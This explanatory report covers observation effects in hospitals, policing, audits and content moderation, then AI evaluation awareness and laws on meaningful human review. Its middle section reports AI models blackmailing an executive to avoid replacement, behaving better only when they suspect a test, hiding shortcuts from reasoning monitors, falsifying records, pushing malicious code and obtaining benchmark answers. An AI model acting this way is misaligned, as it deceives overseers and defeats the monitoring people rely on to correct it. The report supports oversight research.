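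A hospital can't correct for the effect of observation by subtracting a standard amount. Purssell, Drey and colleagues, in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies of varying quality and found effects ranging from a 6.9% fall in adherence to a 65.3% rise. Any organisation that measures its reviewers has the same difficulty. A moderator may catch many more errors during an hour with a supervisor beside them than they usually do alone.

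Knowing someone is watching may also help only if people know what the observer is looking for. People can easily tell what an auditor beside a dispenser is checking. Anthropic's paid testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for, and most still approved the dangerous command.

### Badges that record every nurse

An electronic badge can record a nurse's behaviour all day, whereas an auditor eventually leaves. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied badges that recorded when each person used a hand-hygiene dispenser. Their data covered more than 20 million occasions for hand cleaning in 71 units in 42 hospitals over three and a half years. The units were not chosen at random, but they started using the badges at different times, which helps to separate the effect of the badges from general trends.

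According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, dispenser use jumped from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day when badges began tracking it. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, still well above the level before tracking. Units with poor habits, where patients most needed an improvement, gained less than units that already had good ones.

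Nine units later stopped tracking individuals, and hand cleaning there fell below its level before the badges were introduced. UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall from 35 uses to 28.4, but it also gives 28.4 as the starting level in the main comparison, so one of those figures may be a mistake. Staats and colleagues also report a fall, but without those figures. They suggest that years of tracking had weakened people's own motivation to clean their hands. Managers who dropped the badges may also have lost interest in hygiene in general, and it is hard to separate the two explanations with only nine units.

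### Cameras on police officers

Supporters of police body cameras expected them to calm both officers and the public. According to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, the most frequently cited evidence for this came from a 2012 experiment in Rialto, California. Officers there wore cameras on randomly chosen shifts and used force about half as often on those shifts as on the others.

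Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock ran a much larger trial in Washington, DC, reported in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019). They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them, then followed each police district for at least seven months. The main analysis covered the 1,922 officers in the seven ordinary districts.

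Officers with cameras reported 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year than officers without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more. They also received 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers, with an interval from about 23 fewer to 137 more. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the results for arrests and court cases were similar.

Officers assigned a camera used it, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others. Officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them, which could have hidden an effect by changing both groups, but neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. To check whether bystanders' phones already had the effect people expected from police cameras, Yokum and colleagues looked at uses of force at night, when fewer people are filming. They found no effect from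 the police cameras then either.

Rialto's police force was small, and the same officers worked shifts with and without cameras. An officer who gets used to behaving well on camera may carry the habit into a shift without one, but this would shrink the measured difference between shifts, so it cannot explain the lower use of force on camera shifts. Chance or local conditions are more likely explanations. Other trials in Britain and the United States found less force with cameras at some sites and more at others.

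Recorded footage may also go unwatched. At the average rate, the 1,189 officers would make about 790,000 videos a year, each more than 11 minutes long. Watching them all would take about 145,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time. Officers may have reasonably assumed that nobody would look at most of their footage unless someone complained. That could explain why the cameras changed so little, but the trial did not measure how often supervisors watched the videos or how often officers expected them to.

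### Audits of village roads

A different trial varied people's chance of being checked and measured wrongdoing separately. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Before the work began, officials in 283 of them learned that government auditors would certainly examine the project. Officials in the other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

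After the villagers finished the roads, independent engineers dug holes in them to measure the sand, rock and gravel. Olken's team also surveyed local prices and wages, estimated what each road had really cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The share of money missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain.

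The result is fairly strong. For the roads alone, the gap was 8.5 points. If audits had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, and one way of adjusting for differences between areas shrinks it to 4.8 points. When Olken included the walls and drains built with the roads, the gap was about nine points and remained statistically significant after the same adjustment.

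The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Auditors had already visited some villages once, during construction, but these villages had done no better than those still waiting for a first visit. The officials were therefore responding to the threat of an audit rather than to corrections the auditors had ordered.

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly missing paperwork or broken procedures, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and officials had most reason to fear embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimates that an audit cut the missing share to about 6%.

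In villages that were certain to be audited, officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. This may have been innocent, since an official who wants a better road may hire people he trusts, but Olken thinks one kind of corruption may have partly replaced another.

Olken also tried to strengthen the villagers' own supervision by inviting hundreds more people to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages by handing out anonymous comment forms. On average this made little difference. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that these measures had a large effect in villages where an audit was not certain and none where it was. They argue that people stop watching when they believe a credible authority is doing it for them.

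### The chance of being caught, times the penalty

Economists usually explain deterrence by comparing what people gain from breaking a rule with what they expect to lose. Let *g* be the gain and *F* the penalty. Let *a* be the chance that somebody reviews the act, *r* the chance that the reviewer notices the violation, and *s* the chance that a penalty follows. A person who weighs these things coolly obeys the rule when

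*arsF* > *g*.

People act on the values they believe, which may be far from the true ones. Because the formula multiplies the chances together, a low value for any one can cancel the effect of the others. In the Indonesian villages, *a* rose 25-fold, from 4% to 100%, but the share of money missing fell by less than a third. That makes sense if officials expected few consequences even when auditors found a problem. The audits worked much better where an approaching election raised *F*.

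Hand washing fits the same pattern, even though the penalty for skipping it is only an awkward moment. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds, and a nurse in an auditor's sight can be almost certain that the auditor will notice a lapse. Once the auditor turns the corner, the chance of being noticed, *a*, drops to zero. The slow decline under electronic badges would be expected if staff gradually learned that little happened to people with poor records. However, none of these studies asked people how likely they thought they were to be caught or punished, so this explanation is inferred from their behaviour, and the decline might equally reflect boredom.

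### Days and thresholds that people can predict

Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measure air quality only once every six days, on a schedule fixed in advance. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air was significantly dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap was widest during periods of high pollution, when cities were more likely to break the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to reduce pollution on those days.

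Local governments may also influence when an air-quality monitor runs. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with groups of monitors that seemed to miss measurements strategically when the local government had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Moving to a random schedule would not help if the people being checked can switch off the equipment.

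Random checks don't always improve behaviour, even when nobody can tamper with them. Suppose a factory saves $1,000 a day by leaving its filters off, and is fined if it is caught by a monitor that runs one day in six. If the factory knows the schedule, it runs the filters only on monitored days. If the monitored days are random, it faces a one-in-six chance of a fine each day it leaves the filters off. With a fine of $10,000, the expected penalty is $1,667 a day, so the factory always runs its filters. With a fine of $4,000, the expected penalty is only $667, so it never runs them, and the air is dirtier than under the known schedule. The random measurements do at least show how dirty the air usually is.

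A known confidence threshold has the same weakness as a known monitoring day, because people can work out what will go unchecked. The newspaper's moderators can review 400 comments a day. They read all 200 possible addresses, 200 of the 800 doubtful jokes and none of the 9,000 clear comments. No penalty can deter a writer who knows how to make an address pass as clear, since no moderator will read the comment.

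Suppose the newspaper moves 50 reviews a day from doubtful jokes to random audits of clear comments. It can pick the 50 comments evenly from all 9,000 clear ones, or pick 40 from the 500 that contain a number or street name and ten from the other 8,500. The table shows the chance that moderators catch a violation in each group if they notice 60% of the violations they read, as in an earlier example.

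| Type of comment | No audits | 50 audits drawn evenly | 50 audits, mostly of numbers and street names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible addresses | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Doubtful jokes and insults | 15% | 11% | 11% |
| Clear, with a number or street name | 0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Other clear comments | 0% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

If a ban hurts the writer 50 times as much as publishing the address pleases them, the chance of being caught and banned must exceed 2% to deter them. With audits spread evenly over all comments, that would take 300 a day, three quarters of what the moderators can read, so 50 are far too few. If the newspaper can pick out the 500 comments with numbers and street names, 17 audits among them are enough. The moderators' accuracy matters just as much. If they noticed only 13.6% of violations, like the testers who approved dangerous commands, the newspaper would need about 74 audits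 among the 500, or more than 1,300 spread evenly.

The 50 audits cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. Replacing 50 reviews of doubtful jokes with evenly drawn audits would cost the newspaper 95 a day with perfect moderators, as calculated earlier, but only 60% of that, or 57, with these moderators. A published address costs 500, so the benefit exceeds the cost if the audits deter one every eight days. The audits also provide information about the judge's error rate, which this comparison leaves out.

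Audits discourage persistent offenders more than people who break a rule once. A writer who hides 20 addresses in comments with numbers or street names has about a 63% chance of being caught at least once under the targeted plan, compared with 6% under the even one. Moderators who catch someone can also read that person's other comments, which raises the expected penalty further.

The threat is weak against people with little to lose. A banned commenter may open another account, as the attacker in Tumbler Ridge did with ChatGPT. The newspaper would also have to tell writers that it audits comments at random, because an audit deters only people who know about it. It should not reveal which features attract extra audits, since writers would then avoid them by spelling out the numbers or describing the house. The ten audits spread over the remaining comments give these disguised comments a 0.07%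 chance of being checked. That chance is too small to worry most people, and these audits serve mainly to reveal new tricks.

All these figures are invented, and none of the field studies tested random audits of text. Olken's trial is the closest, but it compared a 4% chance of an audit with a certain one, so it does not show how people respond when the chance rises from zero to one in several hundred. They might ignore such a small chance, or they might overestimate it after seeing one person banned.

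### What watching costs

Watching people takes up reviewers' hours and can also put stress on the people being watched. Ravid and colleagues (2022) conducted a meta-analysis of electronic performance monitoring, covering 94 samples and about 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves workers' performance, but found that it increases their stress whatever form it takes. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less intrusive.

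This is consistent with the hospital results. Badges greatly increased hand cleaning, but they counted one simple act that everyone agrees is right, and most jobs include much that no sensor can count. If a moderation team tracked only the number of comments each person read, moderators might well read more comments but think less about each one.

People may also react differently to software than to a human observer. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with nearly 1,200 people. Some participants recalled being monitored, some thought up ideas while a person or an AI supposedly assessed them, and some imagined working in a call centre. Those monitored by AI generally felt they had less freedom and criticised the monitoring more. In the two experiments with a real task, they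 also performed worse.

The call-centre participants objected less when they learned that the AI was meant to help them improve rather than to judge them. They only imagined the job, so the experiment shows how people expect to feel, and months of real monitoring might make them object more or less. The finding still gives employers a reason to use software's records of reviewers' mistakes for coaching and to leave disciplinary decisions to a person.

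Being watched can also discourage people from doing legal things, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about the US government's surveillance of the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, compared readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after that month. Readership had been rising, but it dropped at once and then kept falling. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that Google searches also fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

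The surveillance had begun years before the public learned of it in June 2013, so a change in behaviour after the news fits the idea that people act according to how likely they think they are to be seen. But both studies used total counts, which cannot show who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism could have been fading anyway after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. Because the news broke only once, fear of surveillance is hard to separate from everything else that happened that summer. The evidence makes a chilling effect likely, but it is much weaker on how large the effect was and how long it lasted.

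This evidence is even weaker as a guide to chatbots. Reading an encyclopedia article about a bomb differs from confiding a wish to hurt someone, and a person in distress may care either less or much more about who is watching. A company that changes its rule for police referrals could look for a chilling effect by comparing how often users ask for help with violent thoughts before and after the announcement. If it introduced the rule in different countries at different times, as the hospitals did with their badges, it could also separate the effect of the rule from that of the news.

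## What AI models do when they appear to know they are tested

Companies use automated judges to watch other AI systems as well as people. An AI agent can take thousands of actions a day, so companies commonly have a second model, called a *monitor*, read its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When the monitor finds something worrying, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026).

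Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside computers during security tests. A first scan covered about 481 million records and passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for closer reading. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

Engineers tune a monitor on examples, many of them from tests. AISI revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, checked it against cases that people had identified by hand, and still treats its counts as minimums. Tuning examples, like the calibration sets for AI judges of text, are useful only if later cases resemble them. A model with *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognises it is probably being tested, may behave differently in tests. Engineers may then set the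 monitor's threshold based on the wrong behaviour and misjudge how many cases will reach reviewers.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

To check whether a model recognises a test, researchers usually have another model search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test". This misses any recognition that the model does not write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus. When AISI asked the models after a task, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time and the older one 12.5%. But the newer version mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one. A company that relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

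The measured rate of test awareness also depends on whether researchers read a model's full reasoning or a summary, and on how strictly they count. In *Value Leakage* (2026), 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts showed clear awareness of being tested, and 53% showed at least weak signs of it. In summaries of the reasoning, the figures were 2.6% and 29%.

Asking the model directly whether it is being tested avoids this problem, but the question itself suggests that it might be. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but doesn't show that it did so while working.

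Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads text. They compare the activations for pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model is talking to a real user or an evaluator. The average difference gives a direction, and a new prompt's position along it is a score for how much the prompt resembles a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that this score separated test questions from real conversations in six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each. But the score's correlation with what the models wrote about being tested stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a randomly chosen direction correlated more strongly with what they wrote.

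To check internal measures against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in words. None of the internal measures they tried could reliably predict when the sign would appear. They consider this an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues. When instructions reminded the model of its role, it marked 99.7% of questions from a well-known exam set but only 5% of requests from a set of harmful ones.

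### Suspicion in 96% of cases

In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

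Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. The company said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

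The 96% figure includes cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, even if it did not conclude that it was. It also comes from one model in one kind of test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) counted only reasoning that treated the exchange as a test rather than a real task, and the rate was below 5% in 11 of 15 models.

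What a model does when it suspects a test matters more than how often it suspects one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records from an automated audit, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because the 43% figure doesn't show whether to expect more or less misconduct in real use than in the audit.

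Test awareness may also be most common in the tests that matter most. Internal signals suggested that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the rate was highest in scenarios such as resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy.

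### Changing what the model believes

Early evidence came from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an email agent at a fictional company that planned to replace it. The model blackmailed an executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control what the model believed in each run, and the same reasoning could have led it both to believe it was being tested and to refrain from blackmail.

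To test whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, an experiment has to change that belief and keep the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

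If a company staffed its review team for the 7% cheating rate it found in tests, but the true rate in use was 34%, the reviewers would face nearly five times as many real cases as planned.

Safety tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but performance rose substantially when the agent was told the test's correct purpose and fell when it was told a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong purpose for the test.

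This may partly explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned both a test and a measure of behaviour. Fable 5.2 may also respond to such hints more than OpenAI's models do.

Researchers can also directly alter a model's internal signal for test awareness. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which suppressing one such signal led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so disruption to the model probably doesn't fully explain the increase. But in an example from *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), strengthening awareness made a model carry out a harmful request it had previously refused. A model may not refuse a request that it treats as hypothetical. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open models in which adding or removing written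 statements of awareness had at most a small effect on the answers. Developers therefore have to measure the effect for each model, because no standard correction will turn a test result into a forecast of behaviour outside tests.

### Google's misplaced penalty

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it reflects what the model does. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that weakened this link because a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

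Suppose an agent takes 500 shortcuts in 10,000 tasks, and a monitor escalates exactly those the agent mentions. At Google's first rate, the monitor escalates 444 and misses 56. At the second, it escalates 318 and misses 182. Escalations fall by 28% even though the agent takes just as many shortcuts, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for better behaviour.

Lowering the monitor's threshold won't help, because the evidence is not in the text. Reviewers would have to check the work itself. If they audited 300 randomly chosen tasks that the monitor had passed, they would expect to find about two shortcuts at the first rate and six at the second, provided they could recognise a shortcut without the agent's account of it.

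OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty about its o3 model, in a test where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between late training and release, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. The model did behave better in that test, but a monitor that reads its reasoning would have much less warning if the misconduct returned elsewhere.

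Telling AI agents that they are being monitored can leave the monitor with less reasoning to read. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they learned that a monitor was watching.

### Is it only pattern recognition?

Test questions are often recognisable, and a model trained on much of the internet will probably notice them. Heidari and colleagues found that two of their models distinguished tests from conversations before any training in how to answer users. OpenAI says that reasoning about oversight does not in itself cause harm. On this view, misconduct in a test may also be weak evidence of how a model would behave outside it, because a model that attacks people it believes are simulated might not attack real ones.

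In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project whose developer had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

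In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had better grounds for believing that nothing was real. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to real systems. A monitor should therefore not treat an agent's statement that nothing is real as a reason to give the case lower priority.

A model that recognises a test can also make the result invalid without endangering anyone. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified a web-search test and obtained the test's answers, so its score no longer measured how well it could search.

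Newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI compared them. Anthropic suggests that improved training may be part of the reason, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Because the models may have recognised the test, both teams are unsure whether the safety problem has been fixed.

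### Observed models and observed people

The field studies found that people's behaviour under observation is a poor guide to their behaviour in general, and the same is true of some models. The size of the effect varies widely in both people and models, and its direction also varies. The effect also seems to depend on whether it is clear what the observer is looking for.

The causes are probably different. The deterrence formula depends on a penalty that people want to avoid, and none of these experiments shows that models change their behaviour to avoid one. Some of o3's reasoning does look like a calculation of risk. In one test, it wrote that it could lie because "they can't check" its answers. But OpenAI attributes such reasoning to training, which rewards whatever earns a high grade. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to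 20.6% during training that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no such tests.

A random audit can deter a person who merely hears about it, but it affects a model most dependably when developers use the findings in further training. That training could teach the model to behave well everywhere, or only where it expects to be checked. OpenAI warns of the second outcome, because training corrects only the misconduct that developers catch. While a careless nurse affects one ward, a habit like this would be present in every copy of the model.

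One advantage of studying models rather than people, such as hospital nurses, is that researchers can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times and change a single line.

### Tests made from real conversations

Making tests look like ordinary use can reduce the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The model judged these to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations, and far less often than it did traditional tests.

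In 13 comparisons where the rate of some kind of misconduct later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. But across all 20 kinds of misconduct tracked for GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real thing, which engineers may be able to fix. Agents are harder to test this way because their tools depend on files and websites that change. A company that used such a forecast to decide how many reviewers it needed would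 still have to compare it with random audits after release.

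## What the law counts as real human review

Organisations usually decide for themselves how many cases their reviewers see, but some laws require a person to take part in decisions about jobs, loans or deleted posts. When US courts decide whether the police need a warrant for a reported file, they ask whether anyone at the platform has looked at it. Laws on automated decisions often set a broader test, which covers what the person knew, what they examined and whether they could change the result.

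Suppose a recruiter handles 200 applications a day, each with an AI's score and a place in a ranking. She invites ten people to an interview and rejects 190. If she spends six hours a day on this, she has 108 seconds for each application. Reading about 430 words, or roughly one page of a CV, at an ordinary speed would take all of that time and leave none to think about the application.

### When a person takes a decision out of the rules

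Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

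The article doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person at the lender formally makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If the court had accepted this argument, neither company would have owed her a full explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score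 and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

The court set no figure for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If the recruiter buys her ranking from another company and nearly always follows it, the ranking may count as the decision. The ruling applies less directly to an employer that runs its own ranking tool, because no second company is involved.

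Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, as the recruiter's ranking does. The Act also lets companies make many more decisions without human involvement, unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. People still have the right to human intervention after a decision is made.

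California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, are more specific. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a tool only if the business uses it to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

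Under all three laws, an employer avoids some or all of the duties for automated decisions if its recruiter is sufficiently involved. This gives the employer a reason to do the least that will count as involvement. The laws are also poorly suited to escalating only doubtful cases. The newspaper lets its AI judge settle clear cases alone, but an employer that did the same with clear rejections would be making solely automated decisions about those applicants, however accurate the AI was.

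### When a person is compulsory

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every "high-risk" system, a category that includes most software for sorting job applications. Under Article 14, the developer must build the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

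The Act leaves open how to carry out this requirement, and doesn't even require someone to read each application. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to carry out or enforce the requirement. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since an employer that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

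Article 14 names automation bias and requires the system to enable its overseers to "remain aware" of it, which is a modest aim. The doctors who listened to heartbeat recordings changed right answers to match the AI's wrong ones, and Article 14 contains no evidence that a warning would have stopped them.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though governments can exempt the police and border authorities. If each person catches 60% of false matches and they make their mistakes independently, together they catch 84%. If each catches only 13.6%, the rate at which testers who saw a dangerous command refused it, together they catch 25%, and fewer if they tend to make mistakes on the same faces.

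Under Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, a social network must decide users' complaints, such as one about a removed post, "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. A network could argue that one employee supervising a program's replies satisfies this wording. The network must also publish how many complaints it received, the median time it took to decide them, and how often it reversed its original decision. A high reversal rate may result from careful reviewers or from poor first decisions, so it doesn't measure the reviewers' accuracy.

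### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly (2026) replaced an earlier AI law with one on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. The law covers a tool that "materially influences" such a decision. It lets the attorney general clarify this term, and his office adopted rules on 19 November.

Under these rules, if an employer reviews an AI score about a person before or during a decision, the score is presumed to have influenced that decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes an example from the adopted text in which a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores. The employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review, but not if the manager simply hired the first name on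 the list.

That evidence can show that the manager independently analysed substantial information besides the score, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". A decision that went against the score also counts as evidence. If the employer's evidence is sufficient, the law doesn't cover that use of the tool.

The rules changed considerably during drafting. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two standards. Under the first, a score was exempt from the law only if its effect was trivial, while under the second it could be exempt if other information played a significantly larger part. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the department chose the second standard,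 which is easier for employers to meet.

The drafts presumed influence only if the decision also matched the score. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter who independently reaches the AI's conclusion looks the same as one who copies it. That is true of a single case, so somebody has to produce further evidence, which the employer can do much more easily than a rejected applicant. The adopted wording that Staney quotes is broader. It has no matching condition, so the presumption starts as soon as the employer reviews the score, whatever the employer then decides.

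A long record is better evidence of real review than a single case. If the recruiter would disagree with 5% of the AI's recommendations, she should overrule about ten a day, and the chance that she overrules none in a day is about one in 28,000. But an employer that knows the attorney general counts disagreements in its favour could tell recruiters to overrule the AI now and then, and a recruiter who does this at random makes the decisions worse.

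The August draft also listed a stronger form of evidence under the first standard, a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before the score was available. An employer can still keep such records, but its recruiter then has to assess every application without the AI's help. The law does not cover tools that only summarise, organise or route information for a person to review, such as a program that sends each application to the right department. It does cover programs that score applicants.

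### A second review for those who ask

If the presumption stands, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The employer has ten days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review, and AI may not assist. The ban on AI assistance addresses a real temptation for reviewers to hand the work to AI. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading.

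The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), said this second reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the first decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer would need training in the subject and in the factors the AI uses, and protection from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. The employer would have to keep a record of the reviewer's name, the times of the review and the evidence available, along with written reasons.

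Under the draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on the harm from the decision, how reversible that harm is, the value of examining the evidence, the cost, and the supply of qualified reviewers. The escalation formula uses similar quantities. If the decision causes severe, irreversible harm and denies someone a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable.

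In one of its examples, a tenant loses a lease because the AI counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared her of. The reviewer has to consider her new evidence, because checking the software would not help her. In another, a shop's AI refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the applicant's credit score was too low, and the review ends there. A review can therefore count as "meaningful human review" even if nobody asks whether the rule was fair to the person.

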